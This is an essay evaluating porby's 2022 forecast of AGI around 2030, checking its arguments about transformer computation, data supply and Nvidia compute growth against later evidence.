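# porby's 2022 case that strong general AI is coming soon, and how it has held up

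## What the post claimed and how its author arrived at 2030

*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* is an essay about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. A writer who goes by porby published it on 28 September 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about the risks of advanced AI, and on the related Effective Altruism Forum. His median estimate for AGI's arrival was about 2030. He wrote the essay for a contest whose organizers gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2043.

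The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had opened that contest five days earlier. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would change the fund's assumptions about AI. It listed the probabilities the fund wanted people to challenge, which were Nick Beckstead's own: 20% for AGI by 2043, 60% for AGI by 2100, and, if AGI came by 2070, 15% that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its future through losing control of it. Anyone who moved the 2043 figure down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000. Accepting porby's median would have raised the 2043 figure above 50%.

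In November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead noted on the announcement that the prizes would very probably never be paid, and he pointed entrants to a contest that Open Philanthropy, another large funder, was planning for 2023. That contest accepted anything posted after 23 September 2022, so porby's essay qualified, and he or she prepared a revised edition for it. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners in September of that year and counted 135 submissions.

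### What the forecast means

Much of porby's evidence came from language models, especially GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020. GPT-3 is a token predictor. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and OpenAI trained the model on a huge quantity of text to assign a probability to each token that might come next, given the tokens so far. To produce a paragraph, software repeatedly runs the model, picks a likely token and adds it to the end of the text. The model is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, which computes at each step how the earlier tokens relate to one another and to the next one. GPT-3 has effectively the same architecture as GPT-1 and GPT-2 but is much bigger.

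A median of 2030 means porby thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by about then. He put the other half of the probability on later dates, so AGI in 2037 would not refute him. The median alone doesn't show how far that half stretches, but he also drew a curve of his probabilities by date. He called it a snapshot of his intuitions and wondered while proofreading whether he should have moved some weight from the long tail to around 2035.

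porby defined AGI as AI capable enough to be "a genuine threat to humanity's future or survival" if people misuse it or if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. The definition did not require consciousness or emotion. Under Beckstead's definition for the contest, AGI would exist once, for any job a human can do, some program could do it for $25 an hour or less. porby thought his own definition was slightly stricter and expected AI to meet both at around the same time. That is debatable, since an AI could become dangerous through a few skills, such as hacking, long before it could do every job. A reader also complained that many technologies might threaten human survival, so the definition is loose.

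The forecast's wording matters more now than it did in 2022. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same about his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Their remarks can't settle a forecast that depends on how dangerous a system is.

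porby also attached a condition to every forecast unless he noted otherwise: the world stays at least remotely normal, or "the gameboard remains unflipped". A nuclear war would void the forecasts. So, awkwardly, might AGI. If it arrives in 2030 and turns the economy upside down, a forecast about computer chips in 2043 lapses, so the long-range hardware forecasts will mostly get a fair test in worlds where AGI came late.

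porby's case has three parts. The first is that researchers have captured a surprising amount of intelligence with little effort, given that GPT-3 writes working code while doing only a fixed amount of computation per token. The second is that more is within easy reach, because the field still advances on hunches and simple tricks. The third is that any consistent picture of all the evidence leads to strange conclusions, a claim for which porby drew on his own history.

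### A record of surprise

porby wrote that in 2008 he would have given a median of 2080 or 2090 for AGI, and "definitely" by 2200. He would have guessed that a computer would beat professional Go players somewhere between 2030 and 2080, and that something like GPT-3 might appear around 2060 or 2070. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, he moved his median to about 2050. GPT-2 felt weird to him, but its output was patchy and he hardly changed his estimate, which he later counted as a mistake. GPT-3 affected him more because OpenAI had achieved it mostly by scaling up. He concluded that if progress did not slow, and something like GPT-4 followed in a few years with further gains, his timelines would have to shrink to around ten years. By September 2022 GPT-4 had not appeared, but enough other advances had, and he settled on about 2030.

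He then used this history to test other people's forecasts, such as a median of 2080 given in 2022. If the previous decade surprised the forecasters, they must once have believed in a much later date, and they can ask themselves whether they ever did. If it didn't surprise them, they must understand AI well enough to have seen the progress coming, and they should be able to say what happens next. porby suspected that most people fit neither description. He thought they had never tracked their probabilities, began to consider the question only after recent progress startled them, and then settled on a date that didn't sound too crazy without taking that progress into account.

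This imaginary person resembled Beckstead, whose odds porby was trying to change, more closely than porby acknowledged. Beckstead described his own distribution as roughly a trapezoid running from the present to 2100, about twice as high at the start as at the end, with a long tail beyond. If that shape holds 60% of the probability, the median falls in the early 2080s, so porby's test applied almost exactly to Beckstead.

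The test's strength depends on how you undo the updates. porby's median moved about 55 years earlier between 2008 and 2022. Adding 55 years to 2080 gives 2135, which plenty of sensible people could have believed in 2008. But porby's expected wait also shrank from roughly 77 years to 8, nearly a tenfold cut. In 2022, a median of 2080 meant a wait of 58 years, and multiplying that by ten puts the 2008 median near 2590, which hardly anybody held. Neither sum is a proper Bayesian calculation, in which evidence shifts weight between particular hypotheses about how AGI gets built, and porby gave no rule for choosing between them. The test is a good prompt for checking one's memory, but it falls well short of showing that 2080 was wrong.

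A related example concerns priors, the probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence. Suppose someone knows only that nobody has built AGI yet and, trying to be modest, treats every moment from now to the end of time as equally likely for its arrival. The chance of AGI in the next thousand years is then about 0%. If some discovery compresses that timeline by a factor of ten trillion, the chance is still about 0%. For example, if time ends in 10^100 years, the next thousand years have a probability of 10^3 / 10^100, or 10^-97. Dividing the whole span by 10^13 leaves 10^87 years and raises the probability to 10^-84. (If time has no end, a uniform distribution over it does not exist.) A prior meant to express maximum uncertainty therefore implies near certainty that AGI won't arrive in any period that matters to anyone alive. porby allowed that enough careful updating could in principle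 rescue such a prior, but he did not trust himself to do it and preferred to throw the prior away.

The arithmetic holds, but it hits few real forecasters. Beckstead's trapezoid already gave a fifth of the probability to the next twenty years.

When porby moved his estimate to 2050, he knew it would be "dumb" to predict another update, because someone who expects to believe in an earlier date tomorrow has reason to believe in it today. A consistent forecaster's expected revisions average out to zero. A run of surprises in one direction can show that the forecaster reacts too weakly, as porby thinks he did to GPT-2. The remedy is to correct once and fully, after which the next surprise may well be that progress is slower than expected.

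porby's surprise could also reflect how little he knew. He admitted that he hadn't known much about where AI was going, and people who know little about a field are often surprised by it. His better evidence is that other forecasters were surprised too. In mid-2021, forecasters on a prediction market estimated how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their forecasts were far too low, even allowing for an interface that kept them from entering very wide ranges.

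But MATH is a benchmark, and people dispute whether progress on benchmarks leads to AGI. A sceptic in the comments brought up chess, which people thought required intelligence until programmers found a heuristic that played it well. On this view, GPT-3 showed that writing was easier than anyone had thought, without bringing AGI any closer. porby argued instead that if the problems we thought were hard are not hard, we should be alarmed. We can't tell which view is right just from having been surprised. One of the speakers in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* describes asking people who expect AGI soon for the steps in their reasoning, and mostly not getting them.

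Progress has also sometimes been slower than expected. Elon Musk said in 2015 that true self-driving cars were two years off, and anyone who believed him spent the following years pushing dates back. porby excluded consumer products, arguing that a car cannot run a very large model on board in real time. That's reasonable, but much of the argument then depends on which surprises one counts.

porby wanted to hear from people whom recent progress had not surprised, and several turned up under *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*. One had kept very wide error bars for eight years, thinking that AGI might need anything from no further breakthroughs to about twenty. This is awkward for porby's rule that less surprise means a better model, since a forecaster who rules nothing out is never surprised. Another reader, who worked on AGI research, said the GPT models had not substantially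 surprised him and named the main hurdle ahead: moving from fast, intuitive thinking to slow, deliberate thinking. That is much more useful, because later models could clear the hurdle or fail to. A third had expected about this much progress since AlphaGo, and his estimate from that time also averaged out at 2030.

### Gary Marcus and the five tests

One commenter nominated Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a persistent critic of deep learning, as the nearest thing to the well-informed sceptic porby was looking for. Musk had recently tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him an even-money bet of $100,000 against it. Others added to the stake, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, put the larger offer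 to him in public. Musk never took it up. Marcus would lose if, in 2029, AI could do at least three of these:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert
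- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

In June 2024 he added that a single system would have to do all three.

porby had written that a well-informed sceptic should be able to give rough predictions about the shape of progress over the coming years. One reader liked the idea and wanted many predictions over months as well as years, which would show much sooner whose model was better. Another reader found the demand misplaced and compared Marcus to a critic reviewing his least favourite genre, who can't foretell the plot of the next science fiction novel but knows he won't be impressed. The bet itself gives little away. Marcus took the year from Musk, and an even-money offer shows only that he put the chance below one half. With a median of about 2030, porby should have been close to indifferent between the two sides.

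Musk never accepted, so nobody settled the ground rules or appointed a judge, and as of late 2026 the five tests have no official score. The proof test is the closest to being passed. AI agents now convert very long published proofs into computer-checked form, but people can still dispute whether this meets the "arbitrary" requirement. The results of the film and novel tests depend on how much error "accurately" and "reliably" allow. Human programmers seldom meet the "bug-free" standard over 10,000 lines. The cooking test needs a robot, but an AI could fail that test and still win by passing three of the other four.

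Marcus has not softened his skepticism. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who say AGI is here mistake benchmark scores for real-world flexibility. In September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus still listed "not make stuff up" among the things that people can usually do and machines struggle with. But the scores have become hard to dismiss. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9% when the test software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

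He eventually committed to a nearer date. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) sets out a bet on ten tasks, including the code and proof tests, legal briefs with no invented cases, and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on odds of 10 to 1. The bet has another year to run.

### The post's forecasts

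One reader saved porby's essay to the Internet Archive so that nobody could later explain its predictions away. The list below gives the predictions that have a date or a number, and two less specific ones. Some measure computing capacity in porby's own unit, the GPT3, which equals 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips, roughly enough to train GPT-3 in a month. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centres, such as Google and Microsoft. Chinchilla is a 2022 DeepMind model whose results showed that developers had trained their largest models on too little data.

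- **AGI:** median about 2030.
- **End of 2022:** at least one large model makes progress on the data problem that Chinchilla exposed.
- **End of 2023:** effectively all new leading models include a technique aimed at that problem.
- **2025:** the field does not regard data as a blocker without promising workarounds (porby put this as a question, but his answer was plain).
- **2025:** Nvidia's yearly output of computing power reaches 20 times its 2022 level (an illustration more than a firm forecast).
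- **2027:** each hyperscaler has between 10,000 and 200,000 GPT3s.
- **2043:** the hyperscalers have at least 1,000,000 GPT3s (over 90%).
- **2043:** computation for machine learning is at least 100 times as energy-efficient as in 2022 (70%).
- **2043:** extremely powerful AI exists, or some other catastrophe has intervened (no figure, but porby could not write a plausible story without one or the other).
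- **2040 to 2060:** the efficiency of conventional hardware stagnates.
- **2100:** reversible computing, which avoids a physical limit on the efficiency of today's chips, is on the market (about 85%).
- **Undated:** the hardware of 2022 is enough for AGI, given the right software (over 90%).
- **Undated:** full self-driving probably arrives before AGI.
- **Risk:** the chance of catastrophe falls the later AGI comes, to perhaps slightly under 15% if it were known to be exactly 50 years away.

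## Evidence from what language models could already do

porby's central argument starts from a weakness. GPT-3 produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers, and it can read at most 2,048 tokens of text at a time. The work it does per token therefore has a ceiling. This is a constant-time step, and any calculation that keeps growing with the size of the problem will at some point no longer fit inside it.

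*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* used integer division as the example. To find the remainder of 52,916 ÷ 7 by the school method, you divide 52 by 7, which leaves 3. Bringing down the 9 makes 39, which leaves 4. Bringing down the 1 makes 41, which leaves 6, and bringing down the last 6 makes 66, which leaves 3. That takes four rounds, and each round after the first needs the previous remainder. A 200-digit number takes about 200 rounds. If GPT-3 has to answer at once, it must do them all within its 96 layers before the first token of the answer appears. It can memorize many small results, and further training might let it do a few more rounds, but it will fail on a long enough number. Writing down each round avoids this problem, because the previous remainder is in the text and each new line takes only one small calculation.

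Yet the same kind of model wrote working code and passable stories. In June 2022 Google's Minerva, a transformer trained further on mathematical text, solved about half the problems in the MATH benchmark. A year earlier, forecasters had expected about 13%. Transformers could also handle tasks other than language. DeepMind's Gato used a single transformer to perform 604 tasks, some of them with a robot arm, and had 0.21% as many parameters as Google's largest language model.

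porby concluded that much of what we call intelligence must be computationally simpler than it had seemed, since it fits into steps too small for long division. Let a model work through many steps, train it to use them well, and its abilities should grow a great deal. "There may not need to be any other breakthroughs," he wrote.

This argument has a gap, because GPT-3 writes a program over hundreds of tokens, and each token is another step that can build on the earlier ones. Minerva wrote its solutions out line by line, and Google got the headline score by sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer. So the best evidence for what a constant-time step can do came from systems that were already taking many of them. porby knew that writing text incrementally leaves less to compute at each token, but he didn't qualify his comparison with division to reflect this. The evidence still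 supports the claim that writing a program or solving a competition problem breaks down into small steps that a network can learn from examples, and that was big news in 2022.

### Is division really too hard?

Several readers disputed the premise. FireToDust pointed out that a transformer does some work for every token in its input, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the input's length. That is correct, and "constant time" holds only when the context has a maximum size, as GPT-3's does. ESRogs questioned the word "crazy", since humans can't divide in one step either and no finite system could do so for arbitrary integers. ESRogs's logic is right, because the impossibility is trivial once the context is capped. But porby was mostly expressing surprise at what GPT-3 *could* do under the cap, which ESRogs's reply doesn't address.

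Complexity theorists make the question more useful by letting the input grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied such transformers when their internal numbers have a length proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, just enough to point to any position in the input. They proved that such a transformer, answering immediately, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Each gate checks whether at least some number of its inputs are on. If certain standard conjectures hold, the transformer can't solve systems of linear equations. The result concerns exact answers on long enough inputs, so it doesn't rule out success at any particular length.

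However, William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington proved in 2002 that division is in TC0, so the known bound on transformers does not rule out porby's own example. Their *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* (2014) retracts part of a corollary but not the theorem.

The remainder problem gives a taste of why. Divided by 7, the numbers 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 leave 1, 3, 2, 6 and 4. Multiply each digit of 52,916, starting from the right, by the matching remainder and add everything up: 6×1 + 1×3 + 9×2 + 2×6 + 5×4 = 59, which leaves 3. None of those products has to wait for another, so a wide machine can compute them all at once. porby was counting the steps of the school method, and there are other methods. (Dividing by large numbers in parallel takes far more elaborate tricks.)

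*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) closed most of the gap between this ceiling and what transformers had been shown to compute. It did so by adding blank tokens after the input, which give the model more room to compute in parallel but contain no written reasoning. With enough of them, an idealized transformer can solve everything in TC0, which by the 2002 theorem includes dividing integers of any length. Practice has moved a little in this direction. Language models released before 2024 got no benefit from filler tokens, but many recent ones do substantially better on mathematics problems with them.

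porby can claw some of this back, because real models store their internal numbers in a fixed number of bits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that padded transformers with constant precision reach only AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have plain AND, OR and NOT gates and cannot count. Multiplication is already too hard for AC0. A lecture from IISc (2015), the Indian Institute of Science, proves it by hiding a counting problem inside a product. The trick works in decimal too: to count the ones in 1011, space the digits out and multiply 1,000,101 by 1,010,101. The result is 1,010,203,020,201, and the 3 in the middle is the count. Anything that can divide can also multiply, since 1/x − 1/(x+1) equals 1/(x² + x), which yields squares, and squares yield products. Under fixed precision, then, porby was right about division.

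His example was unlucky, but the argument doesn't depend on it. He could have used a problem that is probably outside TC0, such as deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. What a transformer learns in training may also fall far short of what it could express in principle. One user reported that GPT-5.5, working without a chain of thought, still made mistakes in a countdown where it had to replace the multiples of 7, even with numbers below 100.

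### What written steps add

porby asserted in 2022 that moving beyond a single constant-time step expands the range of algorithms a model can run. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out by how much. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer, and the gain depends on how its length grows with the length of the input, n:

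- With about log n steps, the model gains very little, and the authors found no concrete problem where it helps.
- With about n steps, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and updates a fixed set of states. Under standard conjectures, a transformer that answers at once cannot do this for every such machine.
- With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

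In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using one token per step. The proof assumes a slightly modified transformer, and running a large model for so many passes is likely impractical, according to the paper. Still, the result strongly supports the second half of porby's argument, that the model can overcome a real limit by writing things down.

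A separate dispute was whether lifting it would bring anything like general intelligence. Hyperion objected that the MATH problems need only short algorithms, so a good score on them is weak evidence of harder reasoning. porby answered objections of this sort by saying they describe the problem more than the problem solver: "The problem we thought was hard just isn't." The two positions are compatible. If competition mathematics takes only short algorithms, Minerva's score is evidence about competition mathematics, and it remains an open question how many other problems are like it.

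Florian Dietz, the AGI researcher, thought the main remaining hurdle was slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists call System 2. He wrote that every model at the time used the fast System 1, and that researchers had simply found ways to rephrase System 2 tasks so that System 1 could handle them. Another commenter, who worked in deep learning, doubted that anyone would overcome the hurdle soon, because AI researchers had already spent two decades trying to build symbolic reasoning systems.

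porby replied on 29 September 2022, the day after publication, that AI built for "actual reasoning" might appear in under two years. He meant something a model would learn in training, and he kept the details back on purpose because they worried him.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, seventeen days before the two years were up. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. In other words, OpenAI rewarded chains that worked, and the model learned to write better ones. This was the first widely available reasoning model, and it fits porby's comment well. But he never said publicly what he had in mind, so the match is an interpretation, and a forecast that something "might" appear can't strictly fail. I would still count it in his favour, because he gave a short deadline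 for a capability that the person he was arguing with thought incredibly hard, and a product fitting the description arrived on time.

The gains were largest on problems where working through many steps helps. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page lists the model at 82% on the hardest level of MATH, against 51% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. On a mock version of the AIME, an American olympiad qualifier, o1-preview scored 31% and GPT-4o scored 6%. GPT-4o could also write out its steps, so these differences come from how OpenAI trained and ran the newer model. The best scores Epoch AI now lists are 98% on that level of MATH and 100% on the mock AIME.

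A more direct test is to remove the written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task can take a human before models that must answer immediately start to fail. That length has doubled roughly once a year. Other researchers found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. Redwood Research attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but the difference is in the direction porby expected. The yearly doubling also shows that models kept improving at what they can do in a single step.

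AI has since moved far past competition problems in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher (Anthropic, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, November 2026). Hyperion's short algorithms can't account for work of that length. Dietz correctly identified the hurdle, and porby was right that token predictors could overcome much of it without a new kind of machine.

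### Are transformers special?

porby argued that progress didn't depend on one lucky architecture, so it needn't stop if transformers reached their limits. He thought transformers won because they came early and were easy to train in parallel, and that much of their structure is there because it seems to help. He pointed to a recurrent network that apparently matched transformers of similar size without using attention, the mechanism that compares tokens with one another. A recurrent network instead reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. He asked how much readers would bet against this one keeping pace at 70 billion parameters.

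Darcey was a little sceptical that slightly better architectures were easy to find, since large companies would surely have found them in the five years since 2017. porby answered that researchers choose transformers for convenience. He had done so himself in his safety research, because a new architecture would have meant more work and been less familiar to readers. He also thought transformers could be varied in so many ways that people could keep improving them for a long time.

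Anyone who took his bet against the recurrent network would have done well so far. No attention-free model is known to have led the field at large scale. Hybrids have done better. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 model families replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones that need less computation. But the Chinese developer MiniMax built a hybrid and then returned to full attention for its M2 model in 2025. The leading American companies mostly keep their architectures secret.

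Attention is less essential than it looked, but Darcey was still right that it had no easy replacement. The claim mattered to porby's timeline mainly in case transformers stalled, which they haven't. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will share its theoretical limits, and in 2024 they and Jackson Petty proved this for a popular family of recurrent models. An alternative that trains as efficiently would probably also need to write out intermediate steps.

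### Chinchilla and the supply of data

The other threat to progress was a shortage of text. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which used about the same amount of computation but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, more than ten times the actual number, and a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion.

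mocny-chlapik saw the need for data as a bottleneck and found it odd that porby went on to discuss hardware, since scaling needs both computation and data. porby replied that Chinchilla was a gain in capability because it had shown everyone how to get much better results with less computation. Few people had worked on data because they hadn't needed to, porby said, and now they would. porby added that humans reason better than GPT-3 without reading trillions of tokens, which shows that learning can be much more efficient.

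Roko compared the internet to coal, a deposit of fossilized intelligence that had set off an industrial revolution and would run out, perhaps bringing one last AI winter in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another worry was that the content of the data limits what a model can learn, so that a transformer trained on text about cooking becomes a very good predictor of recipes, however many tokens it sees.

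porby made three forecasts about this, and they differ a lot in how well anyone can grade them.

porby predicted that at least one large model would make progress on "Chinchilla-related issues" by the end of 2022. This probably came true. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific text, and reported that it kept improving over several passes through the same data. But porby deserves little credit for the forecast, because its wording was so loose that almost any training improvement would have counted.

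**Porby predicted that by the end of 2023, effectively all new leading models would include a technique aimed at it.** Nobody outside the companies can check this prediction, because OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, and porby counted paying for more data as a technique. The general direction was right, since Meta's 2023 Llama models were trained on far more text for their size than GPT-3 was.

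**2025: the field does not see data as a blocker without promising workarounds.** This is the clearest of the three, and porby got it right. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point to Roko's coal analogy, telling a machine learning conference that data was the fossil fuel of AI and that its growth had peaked. But in the same talk he listed possible ways forward, including synthetic data and using more computation when answering. Reasoning models were already using more computation when answering, and OpenAI called o1's training process "highly data-efficient".

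Reinforcement learning also weakens the cooking objection, at least where a computer can check the answers. A model can generate its own attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed, including some that no person has written down. Where answers are hard to check, the supply of good human examples may still matter. The winter Roko predicted could still come by the early 2030s, but there was no sign of it as of December 2026.

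## Evidence from chip sales and the limits of hardware

Training larger models takes more computing power, and in 2022 companies were buying it about as fast as chipmakers could supply it. porby tracked this through Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train large models. Nvidia's driver licence keeps customers from using its cheaper gaming cards in data centres, so its data-centre revenue was a fair measure of demand for machine-learning hardware. That revenue was $0.151 billion in the quarter ending July 2016. It more than quadrupled to $0.655 billion in the same quarter of 2019, then grew nearly sixfold to $3.806 billion in the same quarter of 2022.

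In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, porby treated these sales as evidence about timelines. If AGI is near, the companies closest to the technology should see its promise and spend heavily, so a spike in chip sales is likelier than if AGI is many decades off. A spike doesn't prove that AGI is near, and how strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how much likelier it is if AGI is near. If a spike has a 90% chance when AGI is near and a 45% chance when it is far, seeing one doubles the odds that AGI is near, which raises a 50% belief to 67%. If the chances are 90% and 80%, the same spike raises it only to 53%.

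Nobody has a good way to measure those chances. Companies also buy chips because cloud services and advertising make money, or because their rivals are buying. Some buyers already expect AGI soon, and their orders mostly reflect an opinion that porby shared. But he did say that a sustained slowdown or drop in demand across all the relevant chipmakers would be some evidence against very short timelines.

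### Counting in GPT3s

To turn revenue into computing power, porby used the GPT3, his unit of 1,000 A100s. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. An A100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, does 156 trillion operations a second at the 32-bit setting he chose, so one would need about 2 billion seconds, or 761 months. A thousand would need a little over three weeks, which he rounded to a month. The estimate is based on chips running at full speed, which they never do in training. But an A100 is twice as fast at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use, so the two errors roughly cancel.

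At $12,500 a chip, $3.806 billion buys about 304,000 A100s. That is 304 GPT3s in a quarter, or a little more than three a day. A company that wanted 1,000 GPT3s would have needed ten months of Nvidia's output, at $10 billion to $15 billion, which is less than the $19 billion or more that Google made in profit in a single quarter of 2022. porby thought any of the largest companies could already have trained a model on a million GPUs if it had seen a reason to.

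He then looked three years ahead. If production grew another fivefold, the H100 (the A100's successor) was twice as fast as the A100, and the next chip doubled the speed again, Nvidia would ship 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times as much computing power. Training a thousand GPT-3s would then take two weeks, and 10,000 would take about five months. The doublings were cautious, since by Nvidia's own figures, the H100 trained a model like GPT-3 about four times as fast as the A100.

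### What happened to the revenue

Sales stalled at first. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the fiscal year to January 2023 at $15.0 billion, an average of $3.75 billion a quarter, slightly less than in porby's baseline quarter. On 10 May 2023 he called the revenue forecast probably his largest miss and cited export restrictions. On 25 May he noted that revenue had already recovered. In December he reported that quarterly revenue had risen from $4.28 billion to $14.51 billion in two quarters, and said that a fivefold rise in three years now seemed conservative.

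| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Multiple of July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | $0.151 billion | 0.04 |
| July 2019 | $0.655 billion | 0.17 |
| July 2022 | $3.806 billion | 1 |
| April 2023 | $4.28 billion | 1.1 |
| October 2023 | $14.51 billion | 3.8 |
| July 2025 | about $41 billion | 11 |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 13 |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | 23 |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 28 |

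The July 2025 quarter was the last full one inside porby's three-year window. Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion for the July 2026 quarter, up 117% on the year, which implies about $41 billion for July 2025. Its October 2025 results imply the same figure, since it reported $51.2 billion, up 25% on the previous quarter. The newest number comes from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). So the miss that porby conceded in May 2023 lasted a few weeks, and anyone who had lengthened their timelines because of the flat year would soon have had to shorten them again.

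Revenue is only a rough guide to computing power, partly because prices have risen. Finabase's *$NVDA 200 Billion in data center next year* gives a price of $400,000 for a package of 16 H100s, or $25,000 each, twice what porby assumed for an A100. It also quotes an analyst's estimate of $3.8 million for a rack of 72 newer GPUs, or about $53,000 each, though the rack includes other equipment. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8% in the latest quarter according to Xinhua, so customers are paying about four times what the goods cost to produce. Revenue may also overstate demand. The MSP Summit's *Nvidia CEO Huang Paints Rosy ‘Big Picture’ for AI* lists "circular financing", in which a supplier funds customers who then spend the money on its products, among the fears around the company.

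A count of computing power avoids most of this. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations it can do per second. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. By the chip speeds in porby's essay, an H100 is worth 2.42 A100s, so this comes to 7.2 million A100s, about 24 times the 304,000 he started from. The true multiple is probably higher, because about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2023 came from networking and other non-computing products, which made his starting figure too big. Correcting it gives a multiple of about 31.

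The conversion is loose because porby counted 32-bit operations, and the quarter began just after his window closed. Even so, the twentyfold scenario came true roughly on schedule. The scenario covered only Nvidia. Voronoi's *Ranked* shows that other makers supplied about a third of the new computing power that quarter, including 976,000 H100-equivalents from Google's own chips.

### What the hyperscalers own

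porby used the twentyfold scenario to forecast 10,000 to 200,000 GPT3s for each hyperscaler by September 2027. The lower end equals 10 million A100s, or 4.1 million H100s at the essay's chip speeds, and the upper end equals 83 million H100s.

Google has already passed the lower end. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents (about 12,000 GPT3s), roughly a quarter of the world's total. Most of that is chips Google designed itself, which porby's revenue series could not have captured.

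The other companies were further behind. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had a quarter of the world's total, and the other four averaged about 2.3 million H100-equivalents each, a little over half of the 4.1 million that porby's forecast needs. But they had 21 months left before the deadline. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the four kept up with that, their average passed 4.1 million around the middle of 2026 and will be near 19 million, or 45,000 GPT3s, by the deadline, which is the middle of porby's range on a logarithmic scale.

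The forecast will therefore probably come true, especially since its range spans a factor of twenty. People could still dispute the word "each", because an average can hide one company that lags behind the others, and Oracle is only sometimes counted as a hyperscaler.

A company that owns this much hardware doesn't necessarily train anything with it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out, and Google divides its own chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and products such as search. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is less than porby's minimum for a single hyperscaler. For AGI, the amount of hardware one developer can use probably matters more than the total a cloud company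 owns.

### A million GPT3s, and whether 2022 was enough

porby's forecasts for 2043 are not due yet. On Epoch AI's figures the five companies had about 34,000 GPT3s between them at the end of 2025, so they need another 29-fold increase to reach the 1,000,000 that he thought over 90% likely. At the recent pace that would take less than three years, and growth of about 21% a year would get them there by the end of 2043. Growth does have to continue, though. If the industry simply kept shipping what it shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and no chip ever wore out, the five would end 2043 with roughly 600,000.

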